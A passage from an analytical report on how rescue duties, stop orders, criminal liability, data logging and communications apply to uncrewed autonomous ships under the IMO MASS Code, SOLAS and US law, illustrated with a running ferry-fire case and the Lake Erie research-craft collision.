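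It is also unclear whether an automatic reply such as "alert received" counts as an answer. It could, especially as V/33 requires consultation only "so far as may be possible" and so allows a requisition without a full conversation. However, a requisitioned ship complies by "continuing to proceed", which suggests that its master has already agreed to come. This narrower reading fits the wording better, although the broader one would be more useful to people in distress.

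A rescue centre can avoid most of this difficulty by calling the remote operations centre, getting a reply from a person and then requisitioning the ship. If nobody replies, the rescue centre can ask the flag State to order the master to help, but that is likely to be slow. A mandatory MASS Code could remove the need for a reply by letting rescue services requisition any suitable ship whose remote operations centre has received the alert.

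### MASS Code chapter 21

Chapter 21 of the Code covers search and rescue in less than a page. Its goal is to ensure that search and rescue duties and tasks "are fulfilled". IMO sets four functional requirements that a ship must meet to achieve this goal.

| Paragraph | What it asks for | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 21.2.1 | The master complies with the SOLAS rules on assistance, the rest of the chapter and applicable international law | Whether those rules expect less of a ship with no crew |
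| 21.2.2 | The ship and its remote operations centre have a ship-specific plan and procedures that enable the master to help "when obligated to do so" | When the obligation arises |
| 21.2.3 | People can safely use the rescue equipment on board without a crew | What equipment the ship must carry |
| 21.2.4 | The ship can safely accommodate the people it retrieves until they reach a place of safety | How many people it must hold, and for how long |

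Under the last requirement, survivors should also have information, a way to communicate with the remote operations centre and access to whatever the ship provides for their safety. Survivors would be on board while the master was ashore, so their case has to be an exception to the usual rule that the master is on board if anyone else is.

The third requirement refers only to equipment "provided on board", so on a literal reading a ship with no rescue equipment could satisfy it. That can't be the intention, because accommodation for survivors would be of little use if they couldn't get aboard. A footnote also cites SOLAS regulation III/17-1, which requires all ships to have plans for recovering people from the water, and three guides on recovery and cold-water survival. IMO's *Documents of relevance to SAR* dates the current versions of those guides to 2012 and 2014, so a designer has to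 adapt advice written when merchant ships had crews.

IMO strengthened the chapter during drafting. In the version that Halog analysed, usable equipment and accommodation were "expected performances", a tier of detail below the ship-specific plan. The adopted text makes both functional requirements. However, the chapter contains no figures for sea state, recovery time or number of survivors, so two flag States could approve very different ships under it.

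In the Code's fire chapter, IMO also asks for fire-extinguishing systems that allow for people being on board and warn them before activating. Some ships put out fires by flooding a space with carbon dioxide, which would kill any survivors sheltering there. An operator therefore has to know where the survivors are, and the survivors have to understand the alarm.

### The debate at IMO

The rescue chapter took time to settle. The International Maritime Rescue Federation (IMRF), which represents rescue organisations, took part in the talks in May 2024 and thought the draft largely met the need but lacked detail. The Maritime Safety Committee ran out of time to discuss it that month. A group that meets between the committee's sessions began work on the chapter in September, according to a history of the drafting by IACS (2026), the association of ship classification societies.

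That group's report called for more discussion of whether autonomous ships should have to give only limited assistance. IMRF objected that rescue services rely heavily on merchant ships, particularly in remote areas with few dedicated rescue vessels or aircraft. Even in coastal waters, the nearest ship is often the best hope of rescue. If uncrewed ships that could not recover people replaced crewed ones on an ocean route, a person in the water there would have fewer chances of rescue, even if as many ships passed.

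The working group returned to its December 2024 text in June 2025, when the committee recorded the chapter as final. MarineLink's *Autonomous Ships Must Have Search and Rescue Capabilities* (2025) reports that DNV, a Norwegian classification society, called the outcome a key decision that uncrewed ships should be able to help people in distress. IMO's draft report of the session is more cautious, listing the view that autonomous ships should get no exemption from V/33 among the comments the committee "noted". Noting a view at IMO does not mean adopting it, so the chapter itself is firmer evidence of what governments agreed.

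In *IMO* (2025), its account of the session, the rescue federation IMRF feared that some IMO members might still regard a ship with nobody on board as unable to rescue people, or able to do so only in a limited way. The words "when obligated to do so" allow that view. IMRF planned to ask the committee in 2026 to clarify the status of uncrewed ships, but IMO's report of the May session lists no IMRF paper among those on autonomous ships.

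*IMO's Safety Committee makes headway on Autonomous Shipping Code* (Shahbakhsh, 2025) reports that Shipping Australia, an industry body, wanted governments to introduce rescue responsibilities in phases, starting with autonomous ships that have crews and moving cautiously to crewless ones. It also wanted pilot projects, simulations and protection against faked distress signals. A phased introduction would give engineers time to find out what works, but in the early phases a person in the water might meet a ship that had no means of recovering them.

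Pilot projects would help to settle this if they tested rescue itself. The trials in Italy, South Korea and China that IMO listed in June 2025 concerned navigation, remote operation and connectivity. A ship's ability to follow a route under remote control is not evidence that it can recover a person from the sea. A useful rescue trial would measure how long each recovery took in several sea states, in daylight and darkness. It would also have to allow for people who are injured or too cold to grip a ladder, since a trial with fit volunteers in a calm harbour would reveal little about rescuing ferry passengers at night.

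### Orders to keep clear

A rescue centre directing helicopters and lifeboats may want a large ship to stay away. An order to keep clear has a different legal basis from an order to help, because V/33 gives the rescue service power to requisition ships but not to exclude them.

IMO's *1979 International Convention on Maritime Search and Rescue* (1979) has a chapter on operating procedures that covers coordination among the vessels and aircraft taking part, but gives rescue centres no power to order other ships away. The treaty also does not affect States' claims about coastal and flag State jurisdiction, or the rights and obligations of vessels under other instruments. A country may therefore be responsible for rescue across hundreds of miles of ocean without authority over the foreign ships that cross it.

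On the high seas, UNCLOS gives the flag State exclusive jurisdiction over a ship, with limited exceptions. A rescue centre there can warn a passing foreign ship, directly or by broadcasting a navigational warning, and ask it to keep clear. The centre does not seem to have a general power to compel the ship, but it can ask the flag State to give the order. National law may give the centre that power over ships flying its own country's flag. Inside the territorial sea, the coastal State can use its powers over traffic.

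A master has good reason to agree even without a binding order. A ship that sailed through a rescue could run people down, or its engine noise could make a swimmer's shouts impossible to hear. That would be bad seamanship and hard to reconcile with a duty to assist those people.

Once a ship has joined the operation, however, the on-scene coordinator can assign it a place and a task, which may include waiting at a distance. "Stand by two miles upwind" keeps the ship in the operation, whereas "we no longer need your assistance" releases it. Software that treated both as "keep clear" might resume the voyage while people are still in the water. If in doubt, the operator should ask the rescue centre whether it is releasing the ship.

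### The running case

The container ship's master probably already has a duty to help before the rescue centre calls. The traffic service has reported a burning ferry and people in the water, and information from any source is enough to create this duty. The master should have offered help or recorded a reason for not going, even while following the instruction to detour.

Suppose the rescue centre reaches the operator ten minutes into the detour. The ship is then just under three nautical miles from the ferry. On its original course it would have been about 2.7 miles away, so the detour has delayed it by a little over a minute. If the ship turns directly towards the ferry and slows steadily over its last 1,800 metres, it can stop half a mile short of the ferry in about 15 minutes.

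The master should use the call to explain that the ship can provide shelter, lights, cameras and a radio relay, but cannot lift anyone from the water. The rescue centre might prefer a crewed ship, but here it is short of vessels and requisitions the container ship anyway. Because the operator has answered the alert, the gap in V/33 does not apply, and the master must continue towards the ferry.

The traffic service's instruction to detour is still in force and now conflicts with the requisition. Saving life is a strong safety reason for departing from the detour, but the master should not turn back towards the ferry without telling the traffic service. The operator should report the requisition and ask the two services to agree on an approach that keeps the ship clear of rescue boats. If they can't agree in time, the master can proceed towards a holding position upwind and slow down early,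 which keeps the ship available without taking it among the survivors.

If the ship has equipment that meets chapter 21, some survivors may be able to climb aboard. The operator would direct them to the shelter and find out who is injured. Under V/33, the government responsible for the search and rescue region is then primarily responsible for ensuring that States cooperate to bring them ashore with as little further deviation by the ship as possible. Because nobody on board can treat injuries such as burns, the rescue centre should try to send a medic or move the injured to another vessel early.

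At 20 or 100 nautical miles from shore, the two orders would not conflict, because only the requisition would bind the master. That far out, the container ship might also be the only vessel within an hour of the ferry, which would make it much harder for the master to argue that going to the ferry was unreasonable.

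## Who must obey when nobody is on board

A coast guard officer calls an uncrewed ship by name, but only a person or a company can have a legal duty to obey. On a crewed ship, the responsible person is easy to find because the master is on board. When nobody is on board, the officer has to find out who is master at that moment, and a court may later have to decide whether that person knew about the order.

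### The master ashore

IMO's Code defines an "agent" as a human or software that performs or supervises a control action, such as a change of course. Software can therefore be the agent that steers the ship, but the human master remains responsible for the ship's safe operation at all times and in every mode.

IMO says the master of an autonomous ship may be on board or at a remote operations centre. If that is read literally, somebody else should take command at the end of each shift, because a master who goes home for the night is in neither place. Masters at sea remain responsible while they sleep and another officer runs the bridge, but they sleep on the ship, a short walk away. A company might argue that a master at home with a telephone and a laptop is close enough. The Code does require the master to have access to the ship's alerts at all times, but it doesn't mention working from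 home.

Several other people and companies can affect whether the ship obeys. The remote operator will usually hear the order first and can slow the ship. The company that runs the ship decides how many people are on duty and writes their procedures. IMO lets a separate company manage the remote operations centre, so the master and the operator may not work for the shipowner. The software supplier has no duty to obey the order, but IMO expects software to be traceable to the firms that developed, deployed or operated it, which would matter if a defect had stopped the ship from responding.

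It is unclear how much the master can leave to the operator. IMO's working group discussed separate rules on delegating the master's tasks, but in May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee agreed that the Code did not need them "at this stage", according to IMO's report of the session. An operator who receives an order to stop can reasonably slow the ship before calling the master, as a watch officer would. But accepting a requisition commits the ship to a rescue, and SOLAS gives that decision to the master. Until IMO writes rules, each company will have to list the orders that an operator may carry out alone.

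### A handover in the middle of an emergency

An autonomous ship may have several masters on one voyage, but only one at a time. If command changes with every shift, a two-week voyage with three shifts a day would involve about 40 changes of master, while a conventional ship usually keeps the same master throughout.

Under the IMO's Code, a new master should be fully familiar with the ship and the centre, and should have enough time to understand the ship's situation before taking responsibility for it. If a traffic service's order to stop reaches the first centre two minutes before a planned handover to a second, the first master is still responsible and has to comply. The second master cannot yet understand an emergency that the first has only just heard about, so they should postpone the handover until the ship is safely stopped.

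If the handover goes ahead anyway, the new master needs to know about the order. IMO expects centres to be able to transfer "all necessary information", which must include an order that is still in force. If the handover screen showed only course, speed and engine state, the new master would see a ship that had slowed for no apparent reason and might speed it up again.

The Code has separate provisions for handing over command and the controls. The ship should never be without control during the switch, but the Code does not expressly require command and control to move at the same time. The second centre could have the controls while the first master was still responsible, and that master might have to telephone the second centre to get the ship stopped. This would be hard to reconcile with the rule that the master should have the means to intervene. Companies can avoid the problem by transferring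 both together.

It is harder for the officer who gave the order to know which centre is controlling the ship. IMO wants this to be clear at the centre and on board, but the Code does not provide for telling the authorities ashore. The record attached to the ship's safety certificate lists every centre approved for the ship, so an officer with a copy would know which centres to try, but not which one had control at that moment. If the officer lost three minutes by calling the wrong one, the container ship would travel about 1,300 metres in that time. A centre that has just handed over a ship should therefore take the message and pass it on, even though it is no longer responsible for the ship.

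### One master with several ships

The Code doesn't limit a master to one ship or set a maximum number of ships for each operator. Flag States control this through staffing documents. A centre that runs several ships should have a separate safe manning document for each, plus a general watchkeeping plan that every flag State concerned has approved. If a centre approved to run one ship adds a second, the flag State may have to review the assumptions behind the first approval.

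Suppose the container ship's master also has two other ships at sea, each making 14 knots. While the master spends ten minutes on the ferry fire, each of the others covers 4,320 metres. IMO expects the operators' screens to sort alerts by ship and to let an operator pass one ship's alerts to another workstation. This prevents alarms from building up at one workstation, but it does not make the person who receives them the master. If a second ship then received an order, somebody would have to take command of it, and the Code calls for that person to have time to understand the situation first.

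A centre would therefore need a spare master who was already following the ships. IMO comes close to requiring one. It says that when an emergency alarm sounds, "dedicated human operators, including the master" should be able to take control until the emergency is over, and one master cannot be dedicated to two ships that have emergencies at the same time.

An operator who misses an order because they were busy with another ship has a weak excuse, since the staffing plan is meant to prevent that. Much of the blame may belong to the company that wrote the plan. The flag State would also have to explain why it approved the plan.

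### When nobody is watching

Remote operators may keep watch from ashore under the Code if the watch is "appropriate and effective", and they should always be ready to take over from the software. A flag State may also treat the centre they work from as an extension of the ship's bridge, which makes the international watchkeeping rules for seafarers apply there. At the May session, one delegation thought IMO had too little experience of these centres to decide this and wanted evidence from the trial period first.

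The investigation of the Lake Erie collision gives an example of poor watchkeeping from shore. On the evening of 10 August 2024, a 45-foot recreational boat travelling at about 20 knots hit a 16-foot NOAA research craft about five nautical miles off Monroe, Michigan. The research craft was a SeaTrac SP-48, which is shaped like a surfboard. The impact threw the boat's driver to the deck, causing minor injuries, and did about $100,000 of damage. The research craft was a total loss of about $186,000.

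The remote pilot was working from home, and the craft's navigation cameras and video recording were off, according to The Maritime Executive's *NTSB Calls for Better Regulation of USV Navigational Safety* (2026). The craft was in "adapted hold" mode, returning to preset points whenever it drifted more than 150 feet away. It could not assess the traffic around it or get out of the way. In findings published in October 2026, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) said the pilot had monitored the craft only passively, which was not enough in an area popular with recreational boats. Schuler reports that poor visibility and inadequate monitoring effectively left the craft without a proper lookout.

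The boat's driver was not keeping the best lookout either. The boat's radar and chart plotter were off, which is legal for a boat of that size. But the research craft had only a foot of hull above the water, in three-foot waves, and could not sound a warning. The NTSB concluded that the driver could not easily have seen it.

Swanson (2026), in *Lake Erie Accident Report Faults ‘Uncrewed Vessel’ Watchstanding*, lists the NTSB's six recommendations:

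- The Coast Guard should set national safety standards for uncrewed vessels, including visibility and collision avoidance.
- It should put those standards into federal regulations.
- NOAA should require its uncrewed vessels to be visible enough to other boaters.
- It should test whether other boaters can detect them.
- It should require remote monitoring that suits each vessel's actual autonomy, operating mode and location.
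- SeaTrac should make the SP-48 easier to see, as far as practicable.

The Coast Guard drafted a circular on uncrewed vessels in 2020 and began drafting an instruction in 2021, but it had published neither by the time the NTSB reported. Its officers also seem to have known little about this craft. Two days after the collision, according to NOAA (2024), the Coast Guard was still asking how the craft operated, what lights it had and how it avoided collisions.

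The NTSB was investigating a collision that involved no order to stop or detour. The MASS Code would not have applied to a government research craft even if IMO had adopted it by then. Still, a pilot who is not watching for boats could also miss a call from the coast guard. The fifth recommendation would help with both problems and would suit large merchant ships as well as small research craft. The accident also shows that an uncrewed vessel can still be a hazard after it stops, since this one was holding position as intended in the path of boats whose drivers could barely see it.

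Some people doubt that anyone can keep a proper watch from ashore. In a study Swanson covered earlier, a Coast Guard officer argued that uncrewed vessels do not comply with the rules on keeping a proper watch. If the officer is right, an uncrewed ship under way is breaking the law before anyone orders it to stop. The IMO takes the opposite view and allows a remote watch, but its Code is voluntary and cannot determine what American law requires.

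### The American offence of failing to heave to

A master who ignores a coast guard can face criminal charges. *Criminal sanctions for failure to heave to, obstruction of boarding*, section 2237 of title 18 of the U.S. Code, makes it a crime for "the master, operator, or person in charge of a vessel" to knowingly fail to obey a federal law enforcement officer's order to heave to. Heaving to means slowing down, stopping or adjusting course or speed to make boarding easier. In the running case, the offence could cover a coast guard order to slow down for the boarding party, but it would not cover the traffic service's order to stop or the rescue centre's requisition, since neither is meant to help anyone board.

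The section applies to American vessels and others subject to American jurisdiction. The flag State of a foreign ship can use radio or telephone to consent to enforcement, so the Coast Guard does not have to wait for a letter. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, rising to 15 years if the offence causes serious injury and to life if it causes a death. A master who ignored an order to heave to could face these longer sentences if the ship then ran down people in the water.

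The words "master, operator, or person in charge" do not require the accused to be on the ship. A master ashore clearly fits, and a remote operator who is steering the ship probably does too, as its operator or the person in charge. The case is weaker against someone who only monitors several ships while software steers them. In shipping, "operator" can also mean the company that runs the vessel, and the section does not define the word.

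The next part of the section is much narrower because it applies only to a "person on board". It prohibits forcibly resisting a boarding or giving the officers false information about details such as the ship's cargo or destination. A master ashore who lied by radio about the cargo would not commit this offence, although other laws might apply. Congress passed the section in 2006 and presumably did not anticipate that someone ashore could obstruct a boarding. GAO, the audit office of Congress, notes that American law generally requires or presumes a crew on board and in control.

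Prosecutors would have more trouble proving that the accused acted "knowingly" than dealing with the master's location. In 2010 Congress changed the penalty to cover anyone who violates the section "knowingly" rather than "intentionally". A prosecutor therefore need not show that the accused set out to disobey, but the accused must still have known about the order. If only the software received it, probably nobody knowingly disobeyed.

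A prosecutor might reply that the company knew whatever its software had received, because it installed the software to receive messages on its behalf. Contract law often treats a message as received once it reaches the recipient's computer system. That rule is a poor basis for a prison sentence, because criminal knowledge normally has to exist in somebody's mind. A company can therefore know things through its employees, but normally not through its software.

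The answer might change if someone had deliberately avoided learning of an order to stop. American courts can treat such ignorance as knowledge when a person strongly suspects a fact and takes steps to avoid confirming it. A manager who had the software discard coast guard messages, expecting some to be orders to stop, might meet that test. The prosecutor would still have to show that the manager was the ship's master, operator or person in charge, or had helped someone who was.

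A master may also hear the order and try to stop the ship, but fail because the link is down. On a literal reading, the master has knowingly failed to obey, having heard the order and knowing that the ship is still moving. A court would probably be reluctant to convict somebody for failing to do the impossible, but it might be less forgiving if the master had taken the ship to sea knowing that the link was unreliable.

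British law is less generous to the accused, because a master who disobeys a SOSREP direction has to prove a defence. A master who missed the direction because nobody was at the desk would struggle to show that they did their best to comply or that they reasonably feared for life.

American courts may take a long time to settle these points. TRAC, which compiles data on federal prosecutions, counted only four under section 2237 from October 2025 to March 2026. A coast guard officer can avoid most of the uncertainty by calling the master, repeating the order and keeping a recording of the call.

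### What the data logs would prove

Without such a recording, a prosecutor or an injured person would depend heavily on the ship's own data. IMO's Code calls for logs detailed enough to reconstruct all of the ship's operations, including remote operation and automated decisions. The SOLAS rules on voyage data recorders, a ship's black box, apply to every autonomous ship. The remote operations centre should also keep the data it uses, produces, sends and receives in tamper-proof storage.

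The duty officer in the running case could see only that the ship kept moving after the order to stop. Good logs could later show which of the possible explanations was correct. The table's last column applies the American test of knowledge, assuming the order was to heave to.

| What happened | What the logs should show | Who could have "knowingly" disobeyed |
|---|---|---|
| The operator did not notice the order | The message reached the centre and nobody acknowledged it | Probably nobody |
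| The master refused | Somebody acknowledged the message, the master was informed, and no command to slow down followed | The master |
| The software rejected the command | The operator sent a command and the ship did not carry it out | Probably nobody, unless the master noticed and did nothing |
| The link was down | The ship's radio received the order, but the centre has no record of it | Probably nobody |

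Even complete logs would leave gaps. An acknowledgement proves only that somebody pressed a button, which people sometimes do just to silence an alarm. An order also may not trigger an alert at all. IMO's examples of new alerts include equipment failures and entry into a fallback state, but not an order from an authority. If the traffic service gave the order by voice and the software did not recognise it, the only record might be a few seconds of audio.

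On a crewed ship, the voyage data recorder also records conversation on the bridge, so investigators can hear the master and officers discuss an order. On an uncrewed ship, that discussion takes place in the remote operations centre. IMO asks centres to consider the requirements for voyage data recorders when they store data, but the Code does not expressly require microphones in the control room. Without them, investigators could tell from the logs that the ship did not slow down, but not whether the master had refused the order or misunderstood it.

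The software's part in the decision may also be difficult to reconstruct. A log can show that the software received the order and continued on its course, but contain no reason that a judge could follow. IMO's software principles call for explainable decisions, so a useful log would record how the software classified the message and which rule it then applied.

The minimum storage period is 30 days, the same as for British traffic services' recordings, so both sides' evidence could be gone a month after the incident. The NTSB took more than two years to report on Lake Erie. An authority whose order goes unanswered should therefore ask for the data immediately, even if nobody was hurt.

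The traffic service or coast guard that gave the order may not be entitled to the ship's data. Under the Code, the data should be available to the flag State's government and to marine investigation authorities, which probably include the coastal State's accident investigators. A prosecutor might need a court order, or help from another country if the centre is abroad. Meanwhile, the company that may be at fault has the data. On Lake Erie, the craft's video recording was off, so there was no footage from it.

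### Fault and strict liability

People harmed by a ship that ignored an order will usually seek compensation from the shipowner or its insurer, who can pay far more than the master. Under the usual rule for collisions, an owner pays only if somebody on its side was at fault. Suppose the container ship ignores the order to stop and hits a lifeboat. The survivors would have good evidence of fault if the master had heard the order, but if nobody had heard it, they would have to find an earlier mistake, such as an unattended desk, a master with too many ships or badly tested software. The owner could reply that the flag State had approved the staffing and that the software had passed all its tests.

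Under strict liability, the survivors would only have to prove that the ship caused the harm. At IMO's May 2026 session, one State, which IMO's report does not name, wanted the Code's preamble to emphasise liability, including possible strict liability for ships with higher levels of autonomy. The preamble IMO adopted does not mention liability.

Strict liability is attractive mainly because an owner would gain nothing from not knowing about an order. Under a fault rule, a company whose software loses an order may be better off in court than one whose master heard the order and made a bad decision. Strict liability would also spare survivors a fight over logs that the owner controls. The owner chose the system, can insure against its failures, and may be able to recover some of the money from the software supplier.

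One objection is that the owner of a crewed ship would pay only if somebody was at fault, while the owner of an uncrewed ship would always pay for the same accident. This would discourage people from using uncrewed ships even if they turn out to be safer. A "higher level" of autonomy is also hard to define. If a ship changed modes during a voyage, the liability rule might change too, perhaps minutes before a collision. Applying strict liability to every ship with nobody on board would be simpler, because it is much easier to prove whether a ship had a crew than which mode it was in.

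Strict liability makes most sense for compensating outsiders, who have no say in how the ship is run and little chance of finding out what went wrong. It would do less to make ships obey, because if the container ship ignored the order and happened to miss everyone, there would be no damage to pay for. Only a fine, a prosecution or action by the flag State would then give the company a reason to fix the problem before the next emergency.

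Any international rule on liability would normally come from IMO's Legal Committee, which met from 13 to 17 April 2026 and agreed to a revised road map for its work on autonomous ships. IMO's report of the Maritime Safety Committee's May session gives no dates for the steps in that road map. The 2030 and 2032 targets are for the mandatory safety code. In May, the Maritime Safety Committee only invited the Legal Committee to note the voluntary code.

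IMO's treaty on accidents with hazardous cargo, which makes shipowners strictly liable, shows that a liability treaty can take decades. IMO adopted it in 1996 and revised it in 2010. It passed the required threshold of twelve member States only in 2026, according to Polish Register of Shipping's *Legal Committee (LEG 113)* (2026), and was still not in force. A liability treaty for autonomous ships could easily arrive later than the mandatory Code. Until it does, courts will have to apply existing rules on fault to ships that may have had nobody watching them.

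## How an order reaches the ship and how the ship knows it is genuine

An order can reach an uncrewed ship in four main ways. A traffic service can call by voice radio, and either the ship relays the call to the remote operations centre or software on board interprets it. The service can also telephone the centre or send a digital message that the ship's equipment reads. The table compares these four ways for the running example, in which the ship travels at 14 knots.

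| Path | Who gets the order | What can go wrong | Assumed delay | Distance sailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voice radio relayed to the centre | The operator, and every ship listening on the channel | The link fails, or nobody at the centre is listening | 3 minutes | 1,296 metres |
| Voice radio interpreted by software | The software, and every ship listening on the channel | The software mishears the order or thinks it is for another ship | 10 seconds | 72 metres |
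| Telephone call to the centre | Only the person who answers | The number is out of date, or another centre has control | 1 minute | 432 metres |
| Digital message | The ship's equipment, and other ships if it is a broadcast | The ship lacks the equipment, or nobody reads the message | 30 seconds | 216 metres |

The delays are assumptions, not measurements, and show the scale of the problem. Each delay ends when a person or system able to slow the ship has understood the order.

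### Voice radio relayed ashore

Traffic services normally call ships on VHF, the short-range radio that every merchant ship carries. On an uncrewed ship, the radio picks up the call and the communications link relays it to the centre. IMO's MASS Code calls for remote operators to be able to monitor what the ship receives and to talk through the ship's radio. If this works well, the traffic officer may not notice that the person answering is ashore.

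The link adds little delay. Even through a satellite 36,000 kilometres up, the sound takes about a quarter of a second to reach the ground. Most of the three minutes would pass while an operator who is busy with another ship asks the officer to repeat the call, works out which ship it concerns and finds the master.

The container ship must begin stopping within about 17 minutes, so a three-minute relay still leaves it enough time. If the ferry were only two nautical miles ahead, the ship would have less than four and a half minutes, and the relay would take about two-thirds of that.

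IMO wants the link to keep its full capacity after any single failure. Companies should also rank the ship's data in advance, so that the most important gets through when capacity drops. If a company ranked radio sound below engine readings, its operators could miss an order to stop while still receiving the engine temperature. Operators should know the state of their connection to the ship, so they can at least warn the traffic service if they can no longer hear its calls.

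The Code also extends the SOLAS rules on working language to remote operators. Under those rules, the bridge of a conventional ship uses English for safety calls to shore unless both sides share another language. A remote operations centre in a third country therefore needs English speakers on duty.

Voice radio lets nearby ships hear an order meant for another ship, an advantage that is easy to lose. IALA's *VTS Interaction with a Mix of Conventional, Automated and Autonomous Ships* (2024), a draft guideline for traffic services, notes that all ships on a shared VHF channel can hear both sides of a conversation. If a container ship were ordered to stop, the crew of a tanker half a mile behind it would hear the order and could start slowing down.

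### Software that listens to the radio

Software on board could avoid the relay, but it would have to transcribe the speech, work out whether the call is for this ship, decide whether it is an instruction or only advice, and identify what the officer wants the ship to do. Errors add up over these steps. If the software got each step right 98% of the time, independently of the others, it would mishandle roughly one order in 13.

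Speech recognition is difficult on marine radio because of background noise, unfamiliar accents, ships with similar names and people talking over each other. Engineers often score such software by the share of words it gets wrong, which is a poor guide to safety here. Missing the "not" in "do not pass north of the ferry" reverses the order, but it counts as one error, the same as missing a harmless "please".

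An early experiment at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology used GPT-3, a language model from 2020, and involved nine users. Language models have improved so much since then that the experiment is mainly of historical interest. Nine users would also be too few to show that a current model is reliable enough to stop a ship.

If software handles *n* orders without a mistake, testers can be 95% confident only that its true error rate is below about 3/*n*. They would need about 300 correct orders in a row to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 100, and about 3,000 to show that it mishandles fewer than one in 1,000. Tests should use noisy recordings from several ports and include calls meant for other ships, since a ship that stops for another ship's order is also a hazard.

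If the software repeated the order back, the traffic officer would catch many mistakes, as happens between people. If the officer noticed nine out of ten misunderstandings, the failure rate in the example would fall from about 8% to under 1%, and the call would take a few seconds longer. If the software ignored the call altogether, the officer would hear no reply and could telephone the centre.

For now, it makes sense to let the software slow the ship where that is safe and alert the operator at once, leaving the rest of the order to the operator. A mistaken reduction in speed is usually easy to undo, but a mistaken turn may not be.

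### Calling the centre directly

A telephone call is the quickest way to reach a person who can act, but the traffic service needs the right number, so the US Coast Guard's advice to collect emergency contacts in advance would help. A call also reaches the operator when the link between the ship and the centre is down, although the operator then cannot pass the order on to the ship.

The operator can still tell the officer what the ship will do without a link, such as hold its position or continue for ten minutes and then stop. The officer can use that information to move the rescue boats. IALA's draft calls for traffic services to be able to receive and display information from a remote centre that has lost contact with its ship.

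Other ships don't hear a telephone call, so the tanker's crew would see the container ship slow down without knowing why. The officer should therefore repeat the order on the radio, even after the operator has accepted it by telephone.

### Digital messages

Most merchant ships already carry the automatic identification system (AIS), which broadcasts a ship's identity, position, course and speed by radio. AIS sends an update every two seconds to three minutes, depending on how the ship is moving. It can also carry short messages to one ship or to every ship in range, such as notices of areas to avoid. Its range between stations on the surface is at most about 40 nautical miles, according to *A Pragmatic Approach to VDES Authentication* (2025), so a message from shore would reach the container ship at 20 nautical miles but not at 100.

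The VHF Data Exchange System (VDES) adds faster data channels and a satellite connection to AIS. On 21 May 2026, IMO adopted performance standards for shipboard VDES equipment and a change to SOLAS that will let ships carry VDES instead of AIS. The change takes effect on 1 January 2028 unless enough governments object by 1 July 2027. Even then, a traffic service will not be able to assume that every ship has VDES. It can still reach ships with either system through AIS messages, since VDES equipment includes AIS.

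VDES would work well for the ferry fire because the officer could address a message to every ship in a chosen area without knowing their names. A transmission from a shore station lasts at most about 0.13 seconds (five of the 2,250 slots into which VDES divides each minute), and the container ship moves about a metre in that time.

How soon the message goes out may depend on how the officer sends it. IMO gives first priority to AIS position reports and safety information, third to the faster land-based data channel, and last to the satellite channel. A short safety message could therefore go out before a detailed file describing the same order.

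A message in a fixed format can specify whether it is an instruction, which area the ship must avoid and when the order expires, so the software doesn't have to infer these from speech. The software still has to bring the order to a person's attention. VDES can return an automatic acknowledgement, which shows that the ship's equipment received the message but not that the master knows about it.

### Sending a route that software can read

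Ships and traffic services are also starting to exchange whole routes as data. IALA's *Digital route exchange within VTS operations* (2026), an unfinished draft from March, describes how a traffic service would check the routes. The service would compare each route with the local geography and rules, such as depth limits and one-way channels. It could also check whether the ship would reach a busy place at a suitable time.

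In the running case, the exchange could work like this:

1. The traffic service marks the area around the ferry as closed, and the container ship's route fails the check.
2. The service tells the ship why the route failed and may suggest points along a different one.
3. The ship or its centre proposes a new route.
4. The service checks the new route, and the master approves it.

The traffic service can reject or recommend a route, but under IALA's draft it should not directly alter a route it has already checked. This limit follows IMO's rule that the master approves any change to the voyage plan.

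Route exchange suits a detour better than an emergency stop. If the officer and the master each took a minute to check the new route, the ship would travel 864 metres while they did so. The officer should give the order to stop by voice or a short message, and use route exchange once the ship has slowed down.

Technical specifications are advancing faster than the operating rules. IALA's *Documents to be approved* records that the traffic-service committee approved new versions of its specifications for route exchange and traffic clearance in September 2026. According to the classification society Bureau Veritas, IMO's navigation and rescue sub-committee has prepared operational guidance on route exchange, which will go to the Maritime Safety Committee in December.

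### IALA's draft guidance on who is in command

To choose among these paths, the officer has to know who is in charge of the ship. IALA's traffic-service committee began working on autonomous ships in March 2021. IALA's 2023 working draft, *Provision of VTS to Autonomous and Conventional Ships*, assumed that these ships would have to broadcast whether the master, a remote centre or an automated system on board was in command at any given time. Digital contact with them was to be at least as effective and timely as voice radio.

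The December 2024 draft says a traffic service should know in real time who is in command of the ship and how to reach them, and the officer's display should show both. The service should also know when more than one remote centre may control the ship. It may have to send messages by voice and digitally at the same time so that they mean the same thing to everyone.

In the running case, this display would save the officer from calling a centre that had just handed over the ship. However, it would be only as accurate as the latest report. If the second centre forgot to report that it had taken over, the officer would still call the first, and might waste more time because the display seemed reliable.

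IALA's draft has much less on emergencies. The 2023 version had headings on containing a ship to prevent an unsafe situation and on instructing a remote centre to take control of a ship. In the December 2024 version, the section on emergency response is a single sentence advising traffic services to make sure their procedures reflect the mix of ships. That would give little help to an officer facing an uncrewed ship that keeps moving.

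IALA's Council did not approve the draft. According to IALA's *Update on additional guidance on interaction between VTS and participating ships* (2025), Council members preferred one combined guideline with annexes to a separate guideline from each committee. The traffic-service committee noted that nobody had objected to the content. In March 2025, at the request of IALA's policy panel, it suspended its work on autonomous ships until IALA had agreed on an overarching recommendation. The committee still saw a "critical need" for guidance and began writing new material on how traffic services interact with ships in general.

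IALA has since issued a recommendation, dated 12 December 2025, on digital services for vessels with different levels of autonomy. If this is the recommendation the committee was waiting for, the reason for the pause no longer applies. But IALA (2026) lists the guidelines its Council approved in June, and none is specifically about autonomous ships, though one covers digital communications for traffic services. The committee's September output does not include a replacement for the rejected draft either. The Council was due to meet again from 30 November to 4 December 2026.

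Even if IALA had adopted the guideline, traffic services could have ignored it and still claimed to comply with IALA's main recommendation on setting up such services. But a traffic service that wants to know who is in command can act without waiting for IALA. It can ask for the centre's name and number when the ship first reports, and require an update after every handover.

### Why a voice on the radio proves little

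Nothing in an ordinary VHF voice call proves who is speaking. Anyone in range with a marine radio can claim to be a traffic service. Recognising the officer's voice is little help, since software can now imitate voices well.

Officers on a ship's bridge have always had to judge whether an order is genuine, and they do so mostly from context. They have heard the same traffic service talking to other ships, and they can look out of the window for signs of an emergency, such as smoke. A remote operator can do much the same with the ship's cameras, radar and radio. The shared radio channel also gives some protection, because the real traffic service will often hear an impostor and can tell ships to ignore the message.

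IMO sets a higher standard for data. Paragraph 17.2.10 of the MASS Code, in a chapter about the connection between a ship and its remote operations centre, calls for both to protect the integrity of the data they transmit and ensure that it comes from "authorized authenticated sources". When the ship relays a radio call to the operator, a secure connection can show the operator that the sound came from the ship's radio, but not who was speaking to the ship.

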